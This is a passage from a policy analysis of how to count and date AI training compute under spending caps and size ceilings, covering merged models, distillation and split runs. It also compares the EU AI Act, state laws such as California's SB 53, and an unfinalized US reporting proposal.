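L(merged) = L(a) + L(b) − (compute of the stretches that a and b share)

plus whatever small amount the merging itself takes.

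Suppose a developer trains a base model with 1.0 units of compute in 2027. In 2028 it trains two continuations of that model, one for programming and one for biology, using 0.8 units for each, and then merges them. Each continuation has lineage compute of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. The merged model has 1.8 + 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6, because the shared base counts only once. Adding the two continuations' totals would count it twice and give 3.6.

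The developer trained the base only once, so the extra 1.0 counts computation that never happened. The error grows with the number of branches. Merging ten fine-tuned versions of the same base, at 0.01 each, produces a model with lineage compute of 1.1, but adding the versions' totals gives 10.1. A developer could even double a run's apparent size by averaging its last two checkpoints.

The rule that compute is counted once applies within a single model's total. The base's 1.0 belongs in the totals of both continuations, because a size ceiling applies to each of them separately. Adding up the lineage totals of a developer's models therefore does not give the compute the developer used. Here the four models have totals of 1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.6, which add up to 7.2, but the developer used only 2.6 over the two years.

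The tree also has to record which checkpoint each run started from. If the programming continuation had branched off when the base run had used only 0.6, its lineage compute would be 1.4, because the last 0.4 of the base run would have contributed nothing to it.

The nearest published definition is the "compute causal graph" in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. It includes every computation whose result, if different, could have changed a model's output. That covers training and data preparation, and if an AI model wrote the data, it also covers that model's training. Because the graph is a set of computations, it needs no special rule to count an earlier computation only once when several later ones depend on it. The chain stops where a human has significantly changed the input. How much editing counts as significant would matter a great deal to a developer whose staff revise AI-written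 training data.

### The same training under two kinds of limit

Suppose the 2028 limit is 2.0. If the limit is a spending cap, it applies to the compute used in 2028, which is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The developer complies with 0.4 left, whether or not it merges the two models. If the limit is a size ceiling, it applies to each model, and whether the developer complies depends on the counting method.

| Method of counting | Each continuation | Merged model | Under a size ceiling of 2.0 |
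|---|---|---|---|
| New compute only | 0.8 | 1.6 | All three comply |
| New compute up to one third of the base | 1.8 | 2.6 | The merged model is over by 0.6 |
| Full lineage compute | 1.8 | 2.6 | The merged model is over by 0.6 |
| Parents' totals added (wrong) | 1.8 | 3.6 | The merged model appears to be over by 1.6 |

The wrong total happens to lead to the right conclusion here, but with a ceiling of 3.0 it would have made a lawful model appear to exceed the limit. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake by looking only at the last recorded operation. Because that operation was an average, the regulator would find that the merged model took almost no compute.

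Under full lineage counting, the developer may keep and release both continuations but may not combine them in 2028. If the ceiling rises to 4.0 in 2029, the developer can wait to merge the two models until January 1 of that year and comply under either the completion-date rule or the running-total rule. The only adjustment the running-total rule needs is to start a continued run's total at the lineage compute of its checkpoint instead of at zero.

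The start-date rule fits lineage counting badly, because neither reading of "start date" seems sensible for models that developers keep updating. If a model's start date is the date of its latest run, a developer can raise the limit on an old model by starting a small new run on it. If it is the date its earliest ancestor began training, the base model's 2027 ceiling of, say, 1.0 applies to all its descendants forever, and nobody could lawfully continue training a base that had used the full 1.0.

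### Splitting a run in sequence or in parallel

A regulator can use an aggregation test to decide which declared runs are parts of the same effort, then use lineage compute to add them up. For the test, it could look for shared weights, training on another model's outputs, common control of the companies involved, closeness in time, or a common purpose.

The simplest way to split a run is to stop it partway and declare the rest as a new run. A test based on shared weights catches this, because the second run starts from the weights the first one produced. The test applies regardless of the developer's reasons or the length of the gap between the runs. A regulator could sometimes check the connection between them. For instance, the draft treaty lets its technical body request checkpoints of any run it monitors.

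The same test combines runs that few people would call one effort. If a hospital downloads an open model of 2.0 and fine-tunes it with 0.001, the total is 2.001, which is over the ceiling. On a literal reading, a developer that copies only an image-processing component from an older model would have to count all of that model's compute. The test needs a minimum for both cases. The fraction rule works well for the hospital. For the component, a regulator could count only the training that shaped the copied part, if the developer's records allow it.

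Parallel branches are harder to count. If the developer merges them, counting by shared weights again gives the right answer, as with the 2.6 above. But the developer could keep the two continuations separate and use software to send programming questions to one and biology questions to the other. Customers would then get much of the benefit of a merged model, even though no single model would exceed 1.8.

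One answer is to measure the whole product. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other software to do a task, and proposes counting everything upstream of the final system. The two continuations behind one interface would then total 2.6. This closes the gap, but it also covers products that happen to bundle unrelated models, such as an assistant that calls a separate speech recognizer, so a ceiling on systems would probably need to be higher than one on models.

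A test for common control would instead join the branches whether or not the developer ever combined them. That is right for a spending cap, which should include everything the developer does, but wrong for a size ceiling, because it would count 2.6 against a developer whose largest model is 1.8 by any measure.

The compute spent on a training effort can exceed the compute in the final model's lineage, as a small experiment shows. *MeMo* (2026), which trains a separate model to act as a language model's memory, compares two ways of adding a second batch of documents. Training on each batch separately and merging the results took about 48 GPU-hours in all. Training on the first batch and then retraining on both together took about 72 and gave better accuracy. Excluding the starting model, both final models have a lineage compute of about 48 GPU-hours, because the retrained model does not use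 the weights from the first attempt. A spending cap would also count the 24 GPU-hours used for that attempt. If the cap were tight, this difference alone would make merging attractive, even with some loss of quality.

### Teachers and students

A test based on shared weights does not detect distillation, because the student starts from random weights. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 1.5 in 2027. In 2028 it uses 0.1 to generate the teacher's outputs and 0.7 to train a new student on them. The test treats the student as a new model of 0.7. Epoch AI identifies the student's training, the teacher's training and the generation of the outputs as three sources of compute in such a case. Together they come to 2.3, above a ceiling of 2.0. The developer uses 0.8 in 2028 under either count.

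The compute left out can be most of the total. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the compute used for R1, the stronger model it partly learned from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, still lists distillation among the ways to stay below a compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision by amendment in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

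DeepSeek's models also show why the family tree should consist of checkpoints instead of product names. DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's pretrained base, and V3 learned from R1-type models later in its training, so a tree of product names would make each model an ancestor of the other. Dated checkpoints avoid this loop, and any stretch of training that a model inherits by two routes still counts only once.

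Counting a model as a descendant of any model whose outputs it was trained on would catch distillation, but taken literally, this test would also make nearly every new model a descendant of nearly every old one. Much new text on the internet comes from AI models, so a developer that collects web pages will train on the outputs of many models, most of them other companies'. A workable test would need a threshold, perhaps a minimum share of the training data that comes from an identified model, and developers would then aim just below it.

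A test for copied text would also miss some of what one model can pass to another. A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the scored model need not imitate any of the reward model's output. According to Epoch AI, the makers of Kimi K2 used other models to generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Keep the Future Human's causal graph would cover both cases.

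Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger teacher model called Behemoth. The consistent way to count a teacher's compute is to include all of it, once, in each student's total, because each student benefits from the whole teacher. Dividing the compute among the students would let a developer lower every student's total by training more of them. Under full counting, if the teacher is at the ceiling, every student is over it, even a small, weak model that fits on a phone. A regulator that finds this unacceptable could exempt students that perform clearly worse than their teacher, but the compute rule would then require capability tests.

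A model's outputs can also become training data long after it produced them. In Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme, an example company uses 2% of its compute to answer customers in conversations that it later trains on, and each log entry for this work records whether the output feeds into training. If a conversation happened in December 2027 and the training in March 2028, the developer used the compute before anyone needed to classify it as training compute. The rules for a spending cap must either add that compute to the 2027 total after the year has closed, count it toward 2028, or leave it out.

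### Dividing the work between companies

Suppose company A trains a model with 1.5 units of compute and passes the checkpoint to company B, which adds another 1.5. Each company stays within a spending cap of 2.0. The resulting model has lineage compute of 3.0, so a size ceiling below that catches it, provided the ceiling counts all the training regardless of who did it. This also requires A to tell B truthfully how much compute it used.

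Ownership matters for a spending cap because each company has its own allowance, so a developer could multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. A test for common control addresses this, and it fits the approach to regulating companies in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). But the test doesn't cover A and B if they are independent firms linked by a contract.

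Casper and colleagues go further and treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They say this is meant to stop partners from passing a half-trained model between them to stay below a threshold. Because the definition depends on a formal agreement, two companies with an informal understanding would escape it, and the paper leaves crowdsourced training to more detailed standards. The definition could also cause a problem under a compute cap. If A and B have one small joint project and many separate ones, merging their entire accounts would leave them with a single allowance between them. Combining only the joint project's compute, and dividing all of it between the partners' accounts, would avoid that.

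A developer that pays to query another company's closed model is cooperating with that company more loosely, and often doesn't know how much compute its queries used. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates of that compute. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because an invoice is easy to audit even when the compute behind it is unknown. Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among their main worries about how a company could game its disclosures.

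### Dates and purposes as evidence

A rule could join any two runs that begin within, say, three months of each other. Dates are easy to check, but closeness in time would be a poor test on its own. A large developer has many runs under way in any month, most of them unrelated, and the rule would join them all. It would also miss a run split into two consecutive parts with a four-month pause between them. Developers in a fast race fall behind if they wait, so a time limit would deter some splitting, but it would not delay a developer that already updates its model only once a year.

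Grouping runs by common purpose comes closest to what a regulator cares about. It can in principle cover every way of splitting an effort, including branches that share no weights and companies that share no owner. Tax law uses a similar idea when it combines contracts that the parties negotiated as a package. But a purpose can be defined as broadly or as narrowly as one likes. Nearly every large run at an AI company is meant to produce a better general assistant, so a broad definition would group nearly all of them. Under a narrow definition, a programming model and a biology model have different purposes until the developer merges them.

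Casper and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in basic research, where a company may develop a technique without knowing which model will use it. They accept some ambiguity as unavoidable and would require an auditable report describing each activity and its purpose. Such a report is most useful if the developer files it before knowing the outcome, when inventing a separate purpose for each half of a run is harder.

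| Test | Splits it catches | What it wrongly joins | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Sequential runs, merged branches, checkpoints passed between companies | Minor fine-tuning by others; reuse of one small component | Distillation; separate models behind one interface |
| Training on another model's outputs | Teachers and students, whoever owns them | Models trained on web text that AI happened to write | Reward models and training environments, unless the test names them |
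| Common control | Any split within a company or its subsidiaries | A company's unrelated projects | Independent companies that cooperate |
| Closeness in time | Splits with short gaps | Unrelated runs in the same months | Splits with long gaps |
| Common purpose | All four kinds, if the evidence is good | All of a company's general-purpose models, on a broad reading | Efforts that the developer describes as separate |

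For a size ceiling, shared weights and training outputs are the most important criteria for grouping runs, because both concern what went into the model. Common control matters most for a spending cap. Dates and stated purposes are better as supporting evidence in doubtful cases, such as when a regulator suspects that two companies have an undisclosed agreement.

### How much upstream compute should count

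Researchers disagree about how far back to count even when the facts are clear. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, describes the dispute over whether a threshold should cover pretraining alone or also later training and the compute used to run the model. Casper and colleagues take one of the broader views and would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including teacher models, data generation, repeated computations and discarded branches. They criticize earlier guidance, including a brief from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, for leaving loopholes.

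Discarded branches are the most contentious item. Suppose the biology continuation in the illustration turns out badly, and the developer deletes it and releases the programming one. Casper and colleagues would count the deleted 0.8 if it was part of the same project, which brings the total to 2.6 and puts the released model over the ceiling of 2.0. *Keep the Future Human* excludes trials that people discard on their own judgment, so the total would be 1.8.

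There is a case for counting the discarded versions. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the best, the other nine contributed to the capability of the one it kept, because the developer could not have identified the best without them. The exclusion also seems to depend on a human making the choice. If an automated search picks the winner, a different result in a losing trial could have changed the output, so the losing trials would appear to belong in the causal graph. The draft treaty's definition of a training run also supports counting them, since it includes large-scale searches over training settings.

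Under a size ceiling, though, counting discarded branches can make a successful model unlawful because of a failed experiment. This would give developers a reason to avoid trying alternatives, including safer ones. The 0.8 used in the failed experiment counts toward a spending cap anyway. A regulator with both limits can count discarded branches only toward the spending cap and apply the size ceiling to the compute that went into the final model.

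Casper and colleagues make some exceptions. One is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. A developer at the ceiling could then continue some safety training, but would have to justify each exemption to an auditor. Another exception is for open resources that a developer obtains for free. Casper and colleagues argue that records of how others made these resources are often inconsistent, and that anyone can use them, so they set a minimum that every developer can reach without effort.

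The open-resource exemption makes more sense for deciding which projects deserve oversight than for enforcing a size ceiling. A company that downloads an open model trained with 2.0 units of compute and adds 2.0 units of its own would report only the units it added, even though the resulting 4.0-unit model is not freely available.

They also see that a developer could release its own half-finished model to stop counting it. They suggest that regulators might therefore still count resources the developer itself released recently, for example within the six months before development of the new model begins. In the illustration, if the developer published its base on October 1, 2027 and began the continuations in January 2028, the base would still count and the merged model would be at 2.6. If it had published the base on June 1, the six months would have passed and the merged model would be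 at 1.6. Releasing the base has a real drawback for the developer, because competitors get it too, but a developer that planned to publish it anyway would lose nothing. The window also does not apply to unrelated companies, which could continue from the open base at once.

Heim and Koessler advise measuring only the large pretraining run, which would mean counting far less compute if the 2028 training is treated as enhancement of the base. Both continuations and the merged model would then count as 1.0, leaving out about three fifths of the merged model's compute. Heim and Koessler might not treat the 2028 training that way, though. Apart from one small robotics model, the most fine-tuning they knew of used about 14% of pretraining compute, and a continuation four fifths the size of the base looks more like a second large run.

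They knew that later training can improve a model a great deal, and cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They proposed allowing for this when setting the threshold, and repeating capability tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. That works for a threshold that serves as an initial filter, because later tests can catch models it missed. A cap has no such tests after it unless the legislator adds them. Their worry that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical also applies to caps, and the fraction rule, with small updates added together, addresses most of it.

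Epoch AI's objection applies to any single total, even a complete one. A FLOP of reasoning training can add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggested. Epoch AI argue that the same extra compute would have changed performance very little if OpenAI had spent it on more pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. Two models with lineage compute of 1.2 could therefore have very different capabilities if one used all of it for pretraining and the other used 1.0 for pretraining and 0.2 for reasoning training.

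More recent figures from Kaplan, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, strengthen the objection, at least against counting pretraining alone. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than any of them and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked it before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, later training. A ceiling that counted only pretraining compute would create the same incentive.

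Full lineage compute at least includes the later training. The count could also weight each operation of reasoning training more heavily than one of pretraining, but nobody knows the right weight. Epoch AI points out that the gains depend on the base model and the reward model, and that researchers don't understand well how the different uses of compute interact. Any fixed weight would soon be out of date.

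Separate limits for each stage, such as the draft treaty's lower limit for post-training, avoid the need for a weight, but they give developers a reason to game the boundary between stages. The draft counts reinforcement learning as pretraining when it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks, so a developer could move some of it earlier to use the larger limit. Under a combined lineage ceiling, this reordering would not change the total.

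## How AI laws and official guidance date and total training compute

The laws that count training compute use it as a threshold for duties such as notifying a regulator or publishing documents. None of them sets a periodic allowance, so none directly specifies how to count a run that crosses New Year. Some double counting is also acceptable under these laws, because compute counted toward one model doesn't reduce an allowance for another. But legislators still had to decide which event brings a model under the law and which training counts toward its total, and a cap would require both decisions.

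### The EU's running total

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this class once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as consolidated on July 27, 2026, still has the original 10^25 threshold.

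The word "cumulative" makes this a running total that is not tied to any year. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties begin when the model meets the condition. This is the running-total rule with a constant ceiling, except that crossing the ceiling triggers duties instead of being a breach. The guidelines mainly bind the Commission's own enforcement, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

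A provider may have to give notice long before its model reaches the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of its becoming known that it will. Under the guidelines, the provider estimates, before the large pretraining run starts, all the compute the model will use, including in later stages. If the estimate reaches 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission. Otherwise, it keeps tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notifies if the forecast rises to that level. The justification is that a company has to plan a large run and reserve the hardware for it, so it can know the approximate total before the run begins.

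Suppose a provider plans a model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in January and has nothing to report. In June it decides to add reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The two weeks for notifying the Commission run from June, even if the model's actual total doesn't pass 10^25 until August. This is a sensible way to handle overruns, which are a serious problem for a start-date rule. The forecast has legal effect from the beginning, and the provider can revise it without reopening any past decision. A cap would have to be harsher when a new forecast exceeded the limit, because the developer would have to stop or ask permission, while the EU provider only has to notify the Commission.

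It is hard to establish from outside when something "becomes known", though. Logs can show when a total passed 10^25, and the date a model goes on sale is public, but proving when managers knew they would extend a run may take internal plans and emails. The European Commission makes the test somewhat more objective by asking what a provider can reasonably foresee. I expect few disputes while only two weeks of paperwork is at stake, but would expect many more if the same date decided which year's ceiling applied.

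The EU also lets a provider estimate total compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.17 × 10^25. That tolerance is reasonable for a forecast that triggers a duty, but it would be very generous in a cap. A ceiling rising smoothly by 58% a year, the rate in the 0.2 OOMs proposal, takes about seven months to rise by 30%.

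### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It then specifies which activities count.

| Activity | Counted toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating training data that the public cannot access, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
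| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |

How the rules treat distillation greatly affects a model's compute total. In the earlier teacher-and-student example, the EU total for the student includes only 0.8 of the 2.3 units of compute used to produce it, even when the same company trained the teacher specifically for this distillation.

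Compute spent on discarded work sometimes counts toward the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. The same reasoning could apply to discarded versions of a model. However, the exclusion for lessons learned by people seems to cover at least some failed versions, so the deleted biology continuation from the earlier illustration would probably not count.

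Excluding public data makes practical sense because a provider that collects web text may be unable to tell which parts came from an AI model. The exclusion also lets a developer lower its total by publishing the data it generated, though competitors could then use the data too.

For merged models, the guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined weights, but they give no formula for parent models that share an ancestor. The natural reading is to count the shared ancestor's compute once, but this would be worth stating in any text that sets a compute cap.

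The Act and the guidelines are also somewhat at odds over training after release. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the cumulative total as covering activities meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, providers should monitor the total throughout the model's life, including after release. A provider that crossed 10^25 only through post-release training could argue that the later compute doesn't count. That argument, if accepted, would make a size ceiling ineffective, because a developer could release a small model and then train it without limit.

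### When continued training makes a new model

The European Commission defines "model" broadly, which avoids most disputes about where one model ends and the next begins. A model starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider later develops from that run, even after release. A developer therefore can't reset the compute count by saving a checkpoint and giving the next run a new name.

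The definition works less well for branches. Suppose a base takes 1.0 and is continued separately for programming and biology, at 0.8 each. On a literal reading, the two continuations would be a single model even if the developer never merged them. The model's total could then be 2.6, although each continuation totals only 1.8 including the base. This makes little difference under the AI Act, because models built on a base above the threshold are covered too. But a total of 2.6 would breach a size ceiling of 2.0, while each continuation would comply if counted separately.

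Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Under the guidelines' one-third test, described earlier, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

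The Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same additional data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed amount would cover minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the test as mainly for the future.

If the original model has systemic risk, an outsider that meets the test takes on all the duties and must notify the Commission. For other models, the new provider's documentation need only cover the modification. The test therefore determines who is responsible and for what, but it leaves gaps if used as a general method of adding up compute.

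Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. B's addition is 31% of A's compute, so B isn't a provider under the one-third test, and A did none of the training that took the total past the threshold. If B had added 3 × 10^24, or 37.5%, it would have become the provider, and its total under the rule on starting weights would have been 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission could still act in the first case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying criterion is whether the model changed significantly.

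The guidelines would be even harder to apply if several outside companies modified a model in turn. They compare a modification with "the original model" and do not discuss this case. If each modification is compared only with the version it directly builds on, the companies could together add a large amount of training compute, just as a single developer could through repeated small additions.

### Models under way in August 2025

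The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A model still in training on August 2, 2025 had no grace period, however far the run had progressed.

This transitional rule therefore depends on the date of first release, so it most closely resembles a completion-date rule. A developer that wanted the two extra years had a reason to release early but gained nothing by starting a run early. Release is also easier to check than the start of training, although the European Commission counts some internal use as release, such as use in processes essential to a service for customers.

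Under the guidelines, providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk for release after August 2 were expected to notify within two weeks of that date. Compute used before the law applied therefore counts toward the total. Providers that expected difficulties were to contact the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model of this kind.

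Providers of older models also do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible for past training or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify each such case. A size ceiling would need a similar decision about existing models, because developers cannot reduce the compute already used to train them.

Together, the generous transition and the broad definition of a model can favor providers with older models, which the Commission may not have intended. The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to models released before August 2025 "throughout their entire lifecycle". Suppose a provider released a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in June 2025 and added 3 × 10^24 in 2026. It is legally the same model, so on a literal reading the provider has until August 2027 to meet the duties triggered by the new training. A competitor that used the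 same total compute to train a model from scratch, and released it on the same day as the updated model, would have to comply immediately. A compute cap with this rule would favor companies that had old models to build on, and would encourage them to keep old product lines in order to retain the later deadline.

Enforcement also came in stages, and the Commission could not impose fines during the first year. Since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has been able to demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask a provider to withdraw a model. It still tries technical discussions with providers first.

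The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed other parts of the Act's timetable but kept the 10^25 threshold and the 2027 deadline for older models. The threshold may still change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

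Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure when technical developments make that necessary. It has no rule for a model whose training compute falls between the old and new figures, or for a training run in progress when the figure changes. Whoever drafts the update will have to write such a rule, and would then be dealing with a problem much closer to that of a rising compute cap.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

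The three American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and all count later training as well as the original run toward it. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as part of the total. A developer that pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a "frontier model", although neither stage would reach the threshold alone.

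Under SB 53, a company's obligations depend on more than one date. The law covers companies that have trained a frontier model or, in the words of the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, "initiated the training" of one. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a run, when it has used almost none of the planned 10^26 FLOP. Its report on a particular model is due later, before it makes the model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

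On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed the amendment that put the RAISE Act in its final form. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same kind of total, which includes the original run and any later modifications to a preceding model. The trigger may come slightly later than California's, because *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* summarizes the law as covering a person who "has trained" a frontier model, which suggests that the total must already have passed 10^26.

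The original version of RAISE also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped this condition along with the rule on distilled models. Removing the cost test makes totals easier to compare over time, because the cost of a given number of operations changes with chip prices.

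Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law uses California's formula for total training compute. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that companies must publish their safety documents whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Continued training may therefore push a model over 10^26 operations, or it may change a model already over that threshold enough to require new documents. A developer can't tell from a compute log whether new documents are required for such a model, because that depends on how much the model changed.

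None of these rules makes clear how to count compute when one company continues training another's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the engrossed version that passed its first chamber, counts the original run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24, it has produced a frontier model if the original run counts, or used 2% of the compute needed for one if it doesn't. The first reading seems better to me, because "original training run" would otherwise add little when the preceding model belongs to someone else. New York excludes companies that only use other companies' models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, but a company that retrains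 the weights is doing more than that.

An amendment proposed in the Illinois General Assembly would have relieved the original developer of responsibility when an unaffiliated person modified its model, and made that person a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition. The engrossed text does not include this language. A compute cap would benefit from a similar rule, because otherwise a company that published its weights could have someone else's training counted as its own.

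The only annual test in the state laws is based on revenue. Their heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue passes that mark in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027 without training anything. The laws therefore combine the annual revenue of companies under common control, but measure a model's size by combining the training runs in its line of descent. A cap on compute used per period and a ceiling on model size could use these two groupings in much the same way, with the cap applying to companies under common control and the ceiling to each line of descent.

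California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. If the state regularly raised its threshold, it would need to decide which threshold applied to a run that had already begun.

### SB 1047 and the proposal for quarterly reports

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed its compute threshold to change over time. Until January 1, 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. From that date, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation and updated it every year. The bill would have calculated a model's cost using market prices for compute at the start of training.

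The main duty also applied at the start. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have needed comprehensive safety protocols before they began training. For a run that continued from December 2026 into January 2027, the natural reading is that the old threshold decided whether the developer needed protocols in December. Later duties, such as those before release, could have depended on the new threshold. The same run might then have been subject to one duty and exempt from another. That would be awkward but workable for a list of duties, whereas a compute cap needs a single answer on whether the run is allowed.

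Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model, while a smaller modification would have remained a derivative of the old one. This compute threshold is 30% of the original compute for a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one third, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold is simpler for outsiders, who don't need to know how much compute the original model took, but it becomes stricter in relative terms as base models grow.

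The federal government came closer to setting a compliance period. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have required companies to report every quarter on training above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that each report would have covered the next six months. Mondaq's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies* explains that reports would have covered current activities as well as planned ones.

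The reporting windows overlap on purpose. If companies reported on the last day of each quarter, a run from December 1 to January 27 would appear as a plan in the June and September reports, and as an activity in the December and March ones. This repetition is useful to a department that wants advance warning, but a compute allowance that used the same design would need a rule that counts each run only once. A regulator could still use such reports alongside a cap, since a run first reported after it had begun would deserve a closer look.

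The proposal was never finalized. The AI policy database AGORA listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

### The industry's measurement brief

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its own standard in a May 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. The Forum treats compute as a temporary proxy for capability, useful as one of several triggers for testing a model directly, and argues that developers need a consistent and objective way to measure it. Casper and colleagues discount the brief as a statement of industry interests.

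The case for a common method of counting training compute is sound, and it is stronger for a cap than for a trigger. Two developers with identical distilled student models could report different figures, one 0.8 under the EU's method and the other 2.3 under a broader one. The difference has no effect if both figures exceed a trigger threshold, but under a cap of 2.0 only the first developer would comply.

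### Two laws applied to one checkpoint

| Text | Trigger moment | Continued training | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | When the total passes 10^25 FLOP; notice within two weeks of that, or of knowing it will happen | Same provider: added to the same model. Outsider: becomes a provider above one third of the original | Earlier compute counts; models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
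| California SB 53 | Starting to train a model above 10^26 FLOP; report due before release | Added to the original run | Covers developers that have already trained or begun training such a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Having trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Later modifications added | Past training can bring a developer under the law when it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starting to train a model above 10^26 FLOP; documents due at deployment | Added to the original run | A substantial modification of an existing model requires new documents at deployment |
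| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training begins | Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more makes a new covered model | Compute threshold open to change from January 1, 2027 |
| Commerce proposal (not finalized) | Every quarter | The underlying executive order summed stages of training, according to Epoch AI | Reported together with plans for the next six months |

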